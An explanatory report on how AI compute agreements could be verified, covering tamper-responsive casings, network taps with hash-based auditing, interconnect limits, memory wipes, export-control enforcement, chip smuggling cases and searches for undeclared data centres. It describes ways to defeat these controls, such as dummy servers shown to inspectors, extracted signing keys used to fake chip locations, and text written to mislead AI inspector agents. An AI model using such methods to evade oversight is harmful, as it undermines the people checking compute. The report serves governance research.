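Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they also considered adding the hardware to existing chips. One option is to replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Companies already install their own versions of these cards, and most large training runs send data through them. But an attacker could separate an added component from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so a good casing would matter even more. Changes to the chip's built-in software would be even quicker, but they would depend on the chip's existing security and usually on the manufacturer's help.

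Progress on hardware has been limited. By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in fine detail, which can give clues about its workload. The prototype addressed the monitoring half of the design but not the casing. Later that year, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks through each AI chip, but this was a design for future chips. There seems to be no published test of a complete tamper-responsive casing around a leading AI chip.

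That leaves a large gap in the evidence. The components have a long history in other devices, and Petrie and Aarne think the best existing casings are very difficult to defeat, though a determined state could probably do it. They don't know how much it would cost to break into each additional device, which matters because a state would need thousands of chips for a large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers as an open problem.

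### Why attestation still needs guards or inspectors

A verifier can remotely check a chip's signed statement about its software, but cannot remotely tell whether someone has opened the machine and taken the key that signs it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, point out that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Researchers with physical custody of the equipment have defeated commercial attestation systems and seals, including all 79 types of seal examined in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*.

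A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the protection around the signing key, and somebody has to guard or inspect that protection. The same is true of network taps, memory checks and chips that report their location. Petrie and Aarne think that today's attestation may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For agreements between states, they would add tamper-evident casings, more sensors and intelligence work.

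Even weak seals can help detect large-scale cheating. Suppose a state opens 1,000 of its 100,000 casings and repairs them so well that an inspector would notice only one in ten of the opened casings she checked. If she checked 3,000 casings at random, she would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened casing. The same seals would do little to protect a model's weights, because a thief might need to open only one casing.

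Thiergart and colleagues recommend secure entrances, shielded racks and a rule that nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas. These measures protect a developer from spies and thieves, but a verifier is often most concerned about the developer itself, which employs the guards and holds the keys to the building. The verifier would need her own cameras and seals, guards whom both sides trust, or at least something the developer cannot copy, like the glitter that the British inspectors added to the Norwegian seals.

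## Prototype monitoring inside guarded data centres

A verifier can also learn what the machines inside a guarded boundary are doing by recording everything that crosses it. This works with ordinary AI chips, so verifiers don't have to wait years for new ones. Cankaya described such a system in a June 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The draft covers the whole path from a customer's request to a verdict on compliance, but engineers have so far tried only some of the parts.

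The design puts perhaps a few hundred AI chips behind one boundary that only monitored cables cross. A network tap on each cable copies the data passing through it. Such taps are common outside AI. For example, the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, because European rules require a record of it.

### One request, from question to verdict

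Suppose a customer asks a model to translate a letter. The request enters the guarded group of chips through the tapped cable, and the chips' translation leaves by the same cable. The cable also carries files, maintenance commands and other customers' requests. The tap cuts all this traffic into pieces without separating it by type or customer, and computes a hash of each piece, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the letter would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the letter from the hash.

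Only the hashes go to the verifier. They travel along a glass fibre with a splitter that gives the operator an identical copy. The operator computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares the two sets to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It also retransmits the signal through its own equipment to remove anything hidden in the timing or the light itself. A second splitter lets the verifier's device check that the operator did not alter the hashes.

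The operator keeps the letter and the translation, and lists which hashes belong to each piece of work. It can no longer change its records without causing a mismatch.

Weeks later, the verifier draws a random sample that happens to include the translation. She sends the relevant hashes over a one-way link to an isolated auditing facility on the operator's site, and the operator supplies the letter, the translation and the settings it used. Computers in the facility check that the data match the hashes, run the declared model on the letter again, and compare the new translation with the first one. They then apply the agreed rules, such as a requirement that the model be on an approved list. If every check passes, they release only a confirmation of which hashes they checked, so the verifier never reads the letter.

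If the operator cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hashes, the operator fails the check outright. If the new translation differs from the original, the parties investigate, because the operator may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault. They also investigate if the computers in the facility produce different outputs, and no result leaves the building. A blocked result still gives the verifier a tiny amount of information, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

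Recomputation confirms that the operator ran the declared model on the declared input, but not whether the rules allowed it to. Checking a model against an approved list is easy, but deciding whether an answer helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya suggests leaving such decisions to AI "inspector agents". In one demonstration he cites, an inspector built on Anthropic's model Claude used readings such as power use and temperature to classify work as training or inference. Inspector agents would have to resist text written to mislead them. Because the operator keeps its records, the parties could later re-examine samples with better software.

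### Each side trusts only its own computers

The auditing facility would be simpler if both sides trusted the same chip, but Cankaya considers such trust nearly impossible between rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing the circuit's layout. Three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections have not produced a mutually trusted device of any complexity.

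The facility would therefore contain at least three small clusters of computers. The operator would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three would receive the same data and run the same checks, and a result would leave only if they agreed. The operator could not fake a clean result, because the verifier's cluster would produce a different one. The operator's equipment would also check every outgoing message against its own, which would stop the verifier from smuggling out the letter. The clusters would need different suppliers and software, because comparing their results would not reveal a flaw they all shared.

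Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to trust fully. Each party would therefore pair them with a small, simple device of its own. The device gives the fast chips the letter but withholds the original translation so that a rigged chip cannot copy it, then compares the two translations itself.

Both sides still have to trust some of the equipment, but only the simplest parts. One type of splitter is just two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Inspectors could also take splitters and one-way links to a laboratory without warning.

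### Guards, wiring and sampled inspection

A tap records only the cable it is attached to. If another route leads out of the guarded group, the work that matters can go unrecorded even if every hash is correct. Cankaya therefore makes physical security a prerequisite for the whole design, even though the design requires no chip that both sides trust.

Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Other sensors would raise an alarm if the machines gave off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, one-way links, sensors and seals, and would check who made each device, but would not need to dismantle the AI chips. The operator could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another, to make it harder for the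 verifier to corrupt the inspectors and guards.

This approach avoids having to inspect an advanced chip, which nobody can do, but the problem that replaces it is still difficult. The draft assumes that someone has already installed everything correctly, and it lists how to install and power the taps securely as open questions. In the exercises that Britain and Norway ran, peeling seals and missing building plans caused trouble at this stage.

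Some leakage will remain, because all computers give off faint radio waves, sound and electrical noise. Cankaya thinks that shielding, filters and deliberate interference could keep hidden communication with the monitored chips below a few thousand bits per second, a much more realistic goal than zero. That limit would obstruct ordinary training, because at 1,000 bits per second, a single set of corrections for a model with 671 billion weights would take about 340 years to send.

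The auditing facility needs much stricter protection, because it handles customers' data and the operator's models on computers that the verifier controls. Even a few leaked bits could matter. But the facility might fill only three racks, so guards could protect it far more heavily than a whole data centre.

### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose a secure neutral data centre whose hardware and software both sides examine beforehand. It differs from Cankaya's design mainly in that both sides would have to trust the same machines, whereas Cankaya lets them disagree about whether each processor in the building can be trusted.

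With joint examination, the parties need only one system and don't have to resolve disputes between rival clusters. But it takes time, and it may never be thorough enough for advanced chips. Cankaya makes it a design requirement that states can install the system within weeks or months, instead of the year or more that Harack and colleagues expect.

If a neutral centre served several sites, operators would have to send it confidential records, at least in encrypted form. In Cankaya's preferred version, the records never leave the operator's premises. This requires an auditing facility at every monitored site, and each facility adds another place where secrets could leak. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared facilities would be safer. Both designs also need recording equipment in the monitored data centres.

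### Repeating a computation exactly

Running the same model on the same letter does not always produce the same numbers. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips do billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together.

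An unexplained difference might be harmless, or it might hide information the operator did not declare. Cankaya argues that operators can avoid this problem without slowing their chips by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how they divided the model among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. An auditor can then reproduce the rounding on different hardware. He has demonstrated this with a model of four billion weights, which is small by current standards, and his software was not built for speed. Another method, DiFR, allows small differences and uses a statistical test to assess whether the declared model produced the answer.

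Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing facility, because the verifier would not need any equipment near the operator's data. However, they are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day and a hundred chips nearly 11,000, enough for the random audit of a 200,000-chip fleet described earlier. Such proofs also work with whole numbers and do not naturally reproduce an AI chip's rounding, and most require the operator to publish the model's general structure.

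### What the taps might cost

Taps on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world would probably be cheap, because customers' questions and the answers to them contain little data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that a group of 256 Nvidia chips worth about $10 million would produce some 385,000 tokens a second. With about 250 bytes of formatting per token, the traffic would total 96 megabytes a second, which an ordinary network card could handle.

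A data centre with 200,000 chips has nearly 800 such groups. To be cautious, Cankaya assumes that the real traffic is 100 times as large as his estimate. The taps would then need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transmitters and receivers at $450 each:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

That is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 cost. Even if the true figure were fifty times higher, it would be well below the 1 per cent of hardware costs that Cankaya considers ideal for the whole system.

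The cables inside a data centre carry far more data. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to storage would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the site's cost, and taps on the optical links between chips 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $19 million to $140 million for a site like Colossus 1. The taps between chips would have to record random samples, because there would be too much data to store. Copper cables within a rack are even harder to monitor, and developing a way to do it would take at least a year and require help from the manufacturers.

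These are all estimates on paper, and they cover only equipment. Guards, installation, inspectors and the auditing facility would cost extra. A faulty tap could also be expensive, since Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips can earn about $100,000 a day.

The tap also needs more development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would fingerprint all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. According to Cankaya, the device would also remove information hidden in the formatting of the data. Researchers at Rice University have built something that does this for one trusted owner, but nobody has built a version in fixed circuits, which two hostile states would probably want.

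### Limits on links between chips

A simpler kind of monitoring measures only how much data passes and ignores the contents of the data. The throttled cable that Scher and Thiergart proposed works this way, and MIRI's technical governance team has since supervised a test of it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) begins with a calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Each training step produces about 1.3 terabytes of corrections, which every copy of the model has to send and receive. At one step every ten seconds, this requires roughly 270 gigabytes a second. A rack of 72 chips answering questions might produce 10,000 tokens per chip per second at two bytes each, or about 1.4 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs more than 100,000 times as much communication.

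To see whether the difference appears in practice, they rented two machines with two A100 chips each, connected by a 100-gigabit cable. They trained two small language models across both machines, and separately used other models to produce text, images and short videos. Software on each recorded the traffic between the two machines every 15 seconds.

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
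| Ordinary training | 1–3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Training designed to communicate less | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes per second on average |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated training from inference in every case. The ordinary training run exchanged more than 10 terabytes, which would take about four months at that speed. DiLoCo, the low-communication method, exchanged about a hundredth as much, but its bursts were still easy to detect. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an approved way to load models.

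The result supports the basic idea, but the margin was smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Image generation came close to the limit, and better methods could further reduce the communication that training needs. The test also used models small enough to run on one or two chips, whereas companies often spread a model over dozens. For those larger models, the limit would have to be set around the whole group of chips that serves one copy, and the test cannot show how much traffic such a group would need to exchange with others.

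Sarbakysh and Moskvin also acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify the readings in their version, because the software ran on the operator's own machines. A verifier would need a limiter in the cable itself, inside a casing or room that the operator could not alter unnoticed. They report that Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has built a limiter for individual trays of chips using programmable network cards, a step towards this design.

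A basic link limiter takes only a few weeks to engineer, and it reveals very little because the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. But it cannot distinguish one permitted model from another, or stop training small enough to fit inside a single group. It may also do little against reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Most of that work is inference, so it needs less communication than the training in the test.

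### Wiping memory

A guarded group of chips can accumulate undeclared data, such as a partly trained model. The verifier could require the operator to erase everything periodically and reload only an approved model. She would then have to confirm that the old data is gone without relying on reports from the operator's machines, which might be false.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to check that a machine's memory has been wiped, by filling it with new data. The verifier sends a short starting number, from which the machine computes enough values to fill all the available memory, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recompute them. If the machine answers correctly and quickly every time, it must have stored nearly all of the values, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

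The time limit has to be shorter than the time needed to recompute a missing value. Amodo's engineers assumed a limit of one millisecond. Their processor could compute 40,900 hashes in that time, so they arranged the values to make replacing a missing one take at least 65,536 hashes, or about 1.6 milliseconds. Filling the memory this securely takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to compute many intermediate values that it then discards. The engineers first calculated that filling 130 gibibytes would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections and filling them in parallel made it much faster.

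They first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. It overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory, and all of an attached disk. They then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips, a later version of the H100, and scaled the results up to Nvidia's larger GB200 system:

| What the wipe covers | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Working memory of one GB200 tray | 43 minutes |
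| GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk | More than 24 hours |

The disks are slower than advertised because manufacturers quote speeds that apply only to short bursts. Amodo's test disk was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and took 95 minutes to fill one terabyte. At that rate, fifteen terabytes would take about 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might help, and so might keeping the data centre's disks outside the guarded group.

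The wipe cannot erase everything, because the machine needs some software to carry it out. Amodo Design expects a minimal operating system to keep the unwiped memory below one gibibyte, but this is a goal, not a measurement on a GB200. Flash disks may be an exception, since they have spare capacity that ordinary software cannot reach. Cankaya lists such leftover storage as an unsolved problem.

A daily wipe would put the machines out of use for 3 per cent of the time if it took 43 minutes, and all of the time if it took 24 hours. An operator might accept the 3 per cent loss as part of an important agreement.

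### Amodo's rack and Lucid's testbed

Taps, recomputation and wipes are meant to work together, so testing them separately can miss problems that arise between them. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in summer 2026, describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot is closer to the path of the translated letter than any of the tests above, because it links a record of the traffic to a check of the computation. The description does not include results.

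The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis, memory wipes and the design of the taps. Its published findings suggest that some of this work is further along than the rest. The firm thinks working memory can be wiped within tens of minutes, but treats disks as the next problem to solve. According to Cankaya, it is also still investigating whether splitters can copy the fastest optical links under realistic conditions, since dividing the light must not leave it too weak for the receivers. Whether this works will largely determine whether states could quickly install taps between chips.

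In the second project that Amodo Design describes, the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, a group of friendly attackers who look for weaknesses before real attackers do, tries to defeat the equipment there. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

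That independence could make Lucid's testbed especially useful. Engineers who test their own system tend to try the attacks they have already thought of, and the experiments in Gujarat showed how much results can change when the inspected party does not control the auditor. Designers would also learn more from a published failure than from another success with a cooperative operator. Even so, a red team with a limited budget cannot prove that a powerful state would find no weaknesses.

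### How close the prototypes are to slowing training

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* provides a standard to compare these results with. It considers what it would take to stop an operator from secretly using declared inference chips for large-scale training. It concludes that, with the training methods of the time, at least one of three measures would have to reach a demanding threshold.

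| Measure | Threshold | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Show that declared work accounts for the chips' computing or memory | More than 95% of the computation | No robust demonstration |
| Wipe memory | Every few minutes | 43 minutes per wipe, without disks |
| Recompute outputs | Less than 0.01% of traffic could hide other data | About 1% |

None of the reported results met its threshold. Recomputation would have to be about a hundred times more exact, and wiping would have to be perhaps ten times faster, even without including disks. Wiping that often would also require each wipe to be very brief, or the chips would spend most of their time being erased.

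A reliable wipe must be thorough as well as fast. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* requires the operator to erase more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory, which would leave less than 2 gigabytes in a rack with 20 terabytes. Amodo's goal of one gibibyte would meet this requirement if it applied to the whole rack, but not if each of 18 trays kept that much.

The three measures do not include link limits, because a limit on its own might not slow reinforcement learning much. According to the same analysis, however, states will probably be able to enforce a limit of 100 kilobytes per second on each rack within a year. That is ten times stricter than the limit in the MIRI test and would have interrupted the image generation there.

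The thresholds come from one analyst's judgement after about a week's work, not from an experiment. A verifier who combined several measures might need less from each, since each makes the others harder to defeat. A later, more optimistic note in the same post says that all three measures are feasible at short notice and that prototypes of some of them, most likely the memory accounting and the recomputation, should be ready within months.

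Even measures that met the thresholds might work only temporarily. By the post's estimate, any one of them would probably hold back training for at least a year while developers looked for methods that need less communication. If AI systems greatly accelerated that research, the delay could be much shorter.

### From one rack to a whole site

A test on one rack can establish how fast a tap runs, how often recomputation gives a false alarm, and whether a skilled attacker can defeat the equipment. It is much less informative about a building with 200,000 chips. If each group of 256 chips produced one false alarm a year, the site would have about two a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

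The cables in a working data centre may also carry different data from those in a laboratory. Cankaya's cost estimates start from the size of customers' questions and answers, but a working data centre also carries backups, software updates, maintenance and research experiments. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question. The mix affects both the cost of the taps and how much of the traffic an operator can explain afterwards, whereas engineers in a laboratory know about every program because they started it themselves.

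A rack test also cannot settle where to draw the boundaries between groups of chips. Each group has to be large enough to run a model efficiently but too small for a forbidden training run. For some hardware, this may be impossible without changing the network. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own chips in a single group, and Cankaya thinks an entire frontier training run could take place inside it. Wiping memory is also harder at this scale. The memory of all the connected machines has to be full at the same moment so that no data can survive on another machine, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to erase the memory in network switches.

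The largest difference between a prototype and a working data centre is physical security. Two engineers can trace every cable in a prototype rack in an afternoon, but in a data centre, contractors replace failed parts every day, and power lines, cooling pipes and management networks all cross the boundary. A convincing test would have to run for months in a working data centre, with an operator who was allowed to cheat and guards who did not know when to expect it. The test would still cover only the chips that the operator had declared and placed behind a boundary.

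## Tracking AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

American export controls are the largest attempt so far to enforce a rule on AI chips in places the enforcer has no right to enter. The United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the list of restricted chips several times. To export a restricted chip, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce. The application names the buyer, the destination and the purpose, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. Once the chip is abroad, BIS depends largely on what the buyer reports.

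### End-use checks and the host government's consent

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer. Before BIS grants a licence, its officers may check that the company exists and could plausibly use the goods. After delivery, they may return to see whether the goods are still there. Both visits require the host government's consent. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends officials along, and for long periods it allowed very few.

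In October 2022 BIS introduced a fixed penalty for such delays. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of buyers it has been unable to verify, which makes American suppliers wary and adds paperwork. After another 60 days, BIS can put the company on a much harsher list, and suppliers then need a licence for almost anything they sell it. China soon allowed more checks, and that December BIS took about 25 Chinese organisations off the first list. It moved nine Russian ones to the harsher list because Russia had not let the officers in. A penalty for refusing entry seems to work only on governments that still want something from the inspecting side. China still had a lot of trade to lose, whereas Russia had already lost most of its access to American technology after invading Ukraine.

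BIS is also small. It does a little over a thousand end-use checks a year across everything it controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts. It had about a dozen officers posted abroad in 2025, and for years a single officer covered most of Southeast Asia, through which many smuggled chips pass. Congress gave it $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026.

### Dummy servers and other smuggling cases

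*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In one case, announced in Texas in December 2025, prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with the name of an invented company.

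A larger case began in March 2026, when three people were charged over servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), citing the Justice Department, reports that the diverted servers and technology were worth $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's annual budget. If a server with eight chips costs about $350,000, that sum would buy about 57,000 chips.

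On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that he was working on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the accused allegedly passed American inspections by displaying "dummy" servers, replicas of machines they had already sent to China. One of the three men named in the new indictment is awaiting trial, and the other two are at large.

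If the allegation is true, officers had access to the right building and still reached the wrong conclusion. They could have detected the replicas by switching on a random sample of servers and checking for a signed statement of identity from each chip. But without seals or cameras, even a reliable check only establishes what was there on the day of the visit.

### Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

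Prosecutions give a minimum figure for chip smuggling, because they cover only the smugglers who were caught. Researchers have tried to estimate the rest from advertisements, contracts and interviews.

CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 advertisements for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock listed an average of about 1,200 chips per advertisement for servers and 400 per advertisement for separate cards. Applied to all 132 advertisements, those averages would give between 53,000 and 158,000 chips, depending on the mix of servers and cards, and CNAS put the total at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable, because several sellers might advertise the same chips or exaggerate their stock, and chips already sold would not appear. Combining this with other evidence, CNAS estimated that smugglers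 brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Interviews suggest smuggling on a similar scale. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites journalists who spoke to eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each had evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, for a total of at least $800 million. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 27,000 chips, though some may be counted more than once if the networks sold to one another.

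Contracts are better evidence but reveal much less. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million. Many of these were part of large orders for other equipment, where American regulators would struggle to notice them. The count is a very low minimum, because universities have to publish some of their purchases, whereas private companies and military units can usually keep theirs secret.

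David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes an estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, in 2026. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. An H100 has roughly two fifths of the computing power of a B300, so 100,000 smuggled H100s would equal about 40,000 B300s. That is 0.6 per cent of American output but at least a quarter of Huawei's. The controls may therefore have kept the great majority of chips out of China but let in enough to matter there.

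### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip's owner can report a false address, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server can send a chip an unpredictable number and time how long the chip takes to return it with a signature. The signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 150 km × reply time in milliseconds

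If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much less informative. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables do not run straight, and busy equipment adds delays. For these reasons alone, a chip in Singapore might take 15 milliseconds to answer. Several servers around the region can narrow down the location, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish neighbouring data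 centres.

The method also relies on the secrecy of the key with which the chip signs its reply. An owner who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would reply promptly while the chip itself was in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep a chip off the internet. The missing replies would show that something had happened to the chip, but not where it had gone, and someone would have to visit its last known address. The check therefore lets inspectors skip the many chips that reply properly and concentrate on those that do not.

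Nvidia has offered software called Fleet Intelligence since 2025 so that customers can prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS auditors. The software combines timing with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused.

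The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, less than 3 per cent of the number of data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. Voltgrid News also reports that the signed statements work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100s that smugglers were selling in 2024 belong to an older generation, so the software is of little use for tracking them.

Relying on Nvidia also creates a conflict of interest, because the company earns its money from the customers it would be checking. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict until researchers changed who chose and paid them. Nvidia has appointed no outside body to check its results. However, it will continue its own visits to customers after delivery, and a false statement to BIS could expose it to prosecution.

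### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some form of tracking compulsory, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes it as one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

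Under the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026, the Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on restricted chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal, a statement by the company, or a periodic inspection at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), a writer without legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that only one of these is required and that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. The criticism is sensible, because an owner who knew the inspection date could return the chips beforehand or set up dummy servers. The wording would still allow the Secretary to choose short-notice visits.

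The industry has objected mainly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing and the company did not comment, though its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable. Sputnik reports that three security companies, all of which develop location technology, wrote to Congress in favour of the bill and would profit if it passed.

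### What could reveal an undeclared data centre

Location software helps track known chips. It does not search for undeclared data centres, and inspecting a sample of declared sites cannot find them either. To find them, a verifier has to look for what any large group of chips needs.

One way to find an undeclared data centre is by its power use. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need 14 megawatts and 500,000 need 700 megawatts. A single 700-megawatt site would require either its own power station or large substations and transmission lines, which are visible in satellite images. But a government could divide the chips among 50 sites of 14 megawatts, each using no more electricity than a medium-sized factory. Grid records might reveal a steady load day and night, which is typical of AI training, but the government being checked usually controls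 those records.

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, which cooling towers and fans release into the air. Infrared cameras may detect this heat, especially on cold nights, but they cannot easily distinguish it from the heat of a chemical plant or steelworks. An operator could therefore hide a data centre by building it next to one.

A verifier has months to spot a data centre while it is being built, because foundations, cooling units and generators are visible before the roof is finished. Epoch AI begins its search for AI data centres with news, satellite images and its own earlier research, then looks for permits and company disclosures. Its coverage of the world's AI computing rose from about 15 per cent in November 2025 to 46 per cent a year later. The rest is not necessarily secret, since much of it may be in small or mixed-use sites. But most of the data centres Epoch AI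 finds belong to companies that are advertising them. A secret project would have no announcement for analysts to start from, and a government could convert an existing factory without changing its roof. Public records can mislead even when a site has been announced. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with official accounts of two sites, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, and found that announcements, permits and construction timelines did not always match what was on the ground.

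Suppose a country has 5,000 industrial sites of about the right size, and 50 of them are secret data centres. Analysts look at power use, heat and construction, and flag 90 per cent of the secret sites but also 5 per cent of the others. Their list would contain 45 secret data centres and about 248 other sites. It would take nearly 300 visits to find all 45, but ten visits chosen at random from the list would have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one. It is therefore much easier to show that a country is cheating than to find everything it has hidden. If one discovery brought a heavy penalty, the verifier might need to find only one site.

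Inspectors need a right to enter undeclared sites for these visits. Governments have been reluctant to request challenge inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites, and they might be even more reluctant if five in six accusations were wrong.

### Following chips from the factory

A verifier can also start with the factories and follow the chips forwards. This works like the accounts of a nuclear plant:

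chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips in declared sites − chips scrapped

Factory records are a good source because very few companies make advanced chips. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory packaged with these chips, so their records provide a second count. If a manufacturer reported 100,000 chips but had bought enough memory for 130,000, inspectors could ask about the difference. Sellers of cooling equipment, network switches and transformers also have records of large orders, though most of these products have many ordinary uses.

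Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, but an inventory would begin with millions of chips that companies had already sold, sometimes through several middlemen, to owners who never had to register them. Some of these chips have broken down and others are in storage. If the world had the equivalent of 200 million H100s, a 1 per cent error would leave the equivalent of 2 million unaccounted for. The inventory would also omit chips from secret factories. Huawei's estimated output is small by world standards, but a verifier who relied on Taiwanese production records would miss all of it.

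People who work on a secret project may reveal what instruments cannot detect. If 1,000 people knew about it and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it each year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would do so in any year. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more people than that, and it was 1989 before a senior scientist defected and described it to British intelligence. The Soviet state watched its staff closely, told many of them only what they needed to know, and could punish their families. A private company in an open society would find it much harder to keep such a secret.

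### How much computing could stay hidden

Very few estimates exist, and the most detailed come from a scenario rather than from measurement. *AI 2040* (July 2026), by the research group AI Futures Project, recommends a "Plan A" under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, until 2040. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips. It reportedly assumes that developing the tools would take one or two years, and that about ten years would pass before anyone could build up large amounts of untrackable computing.

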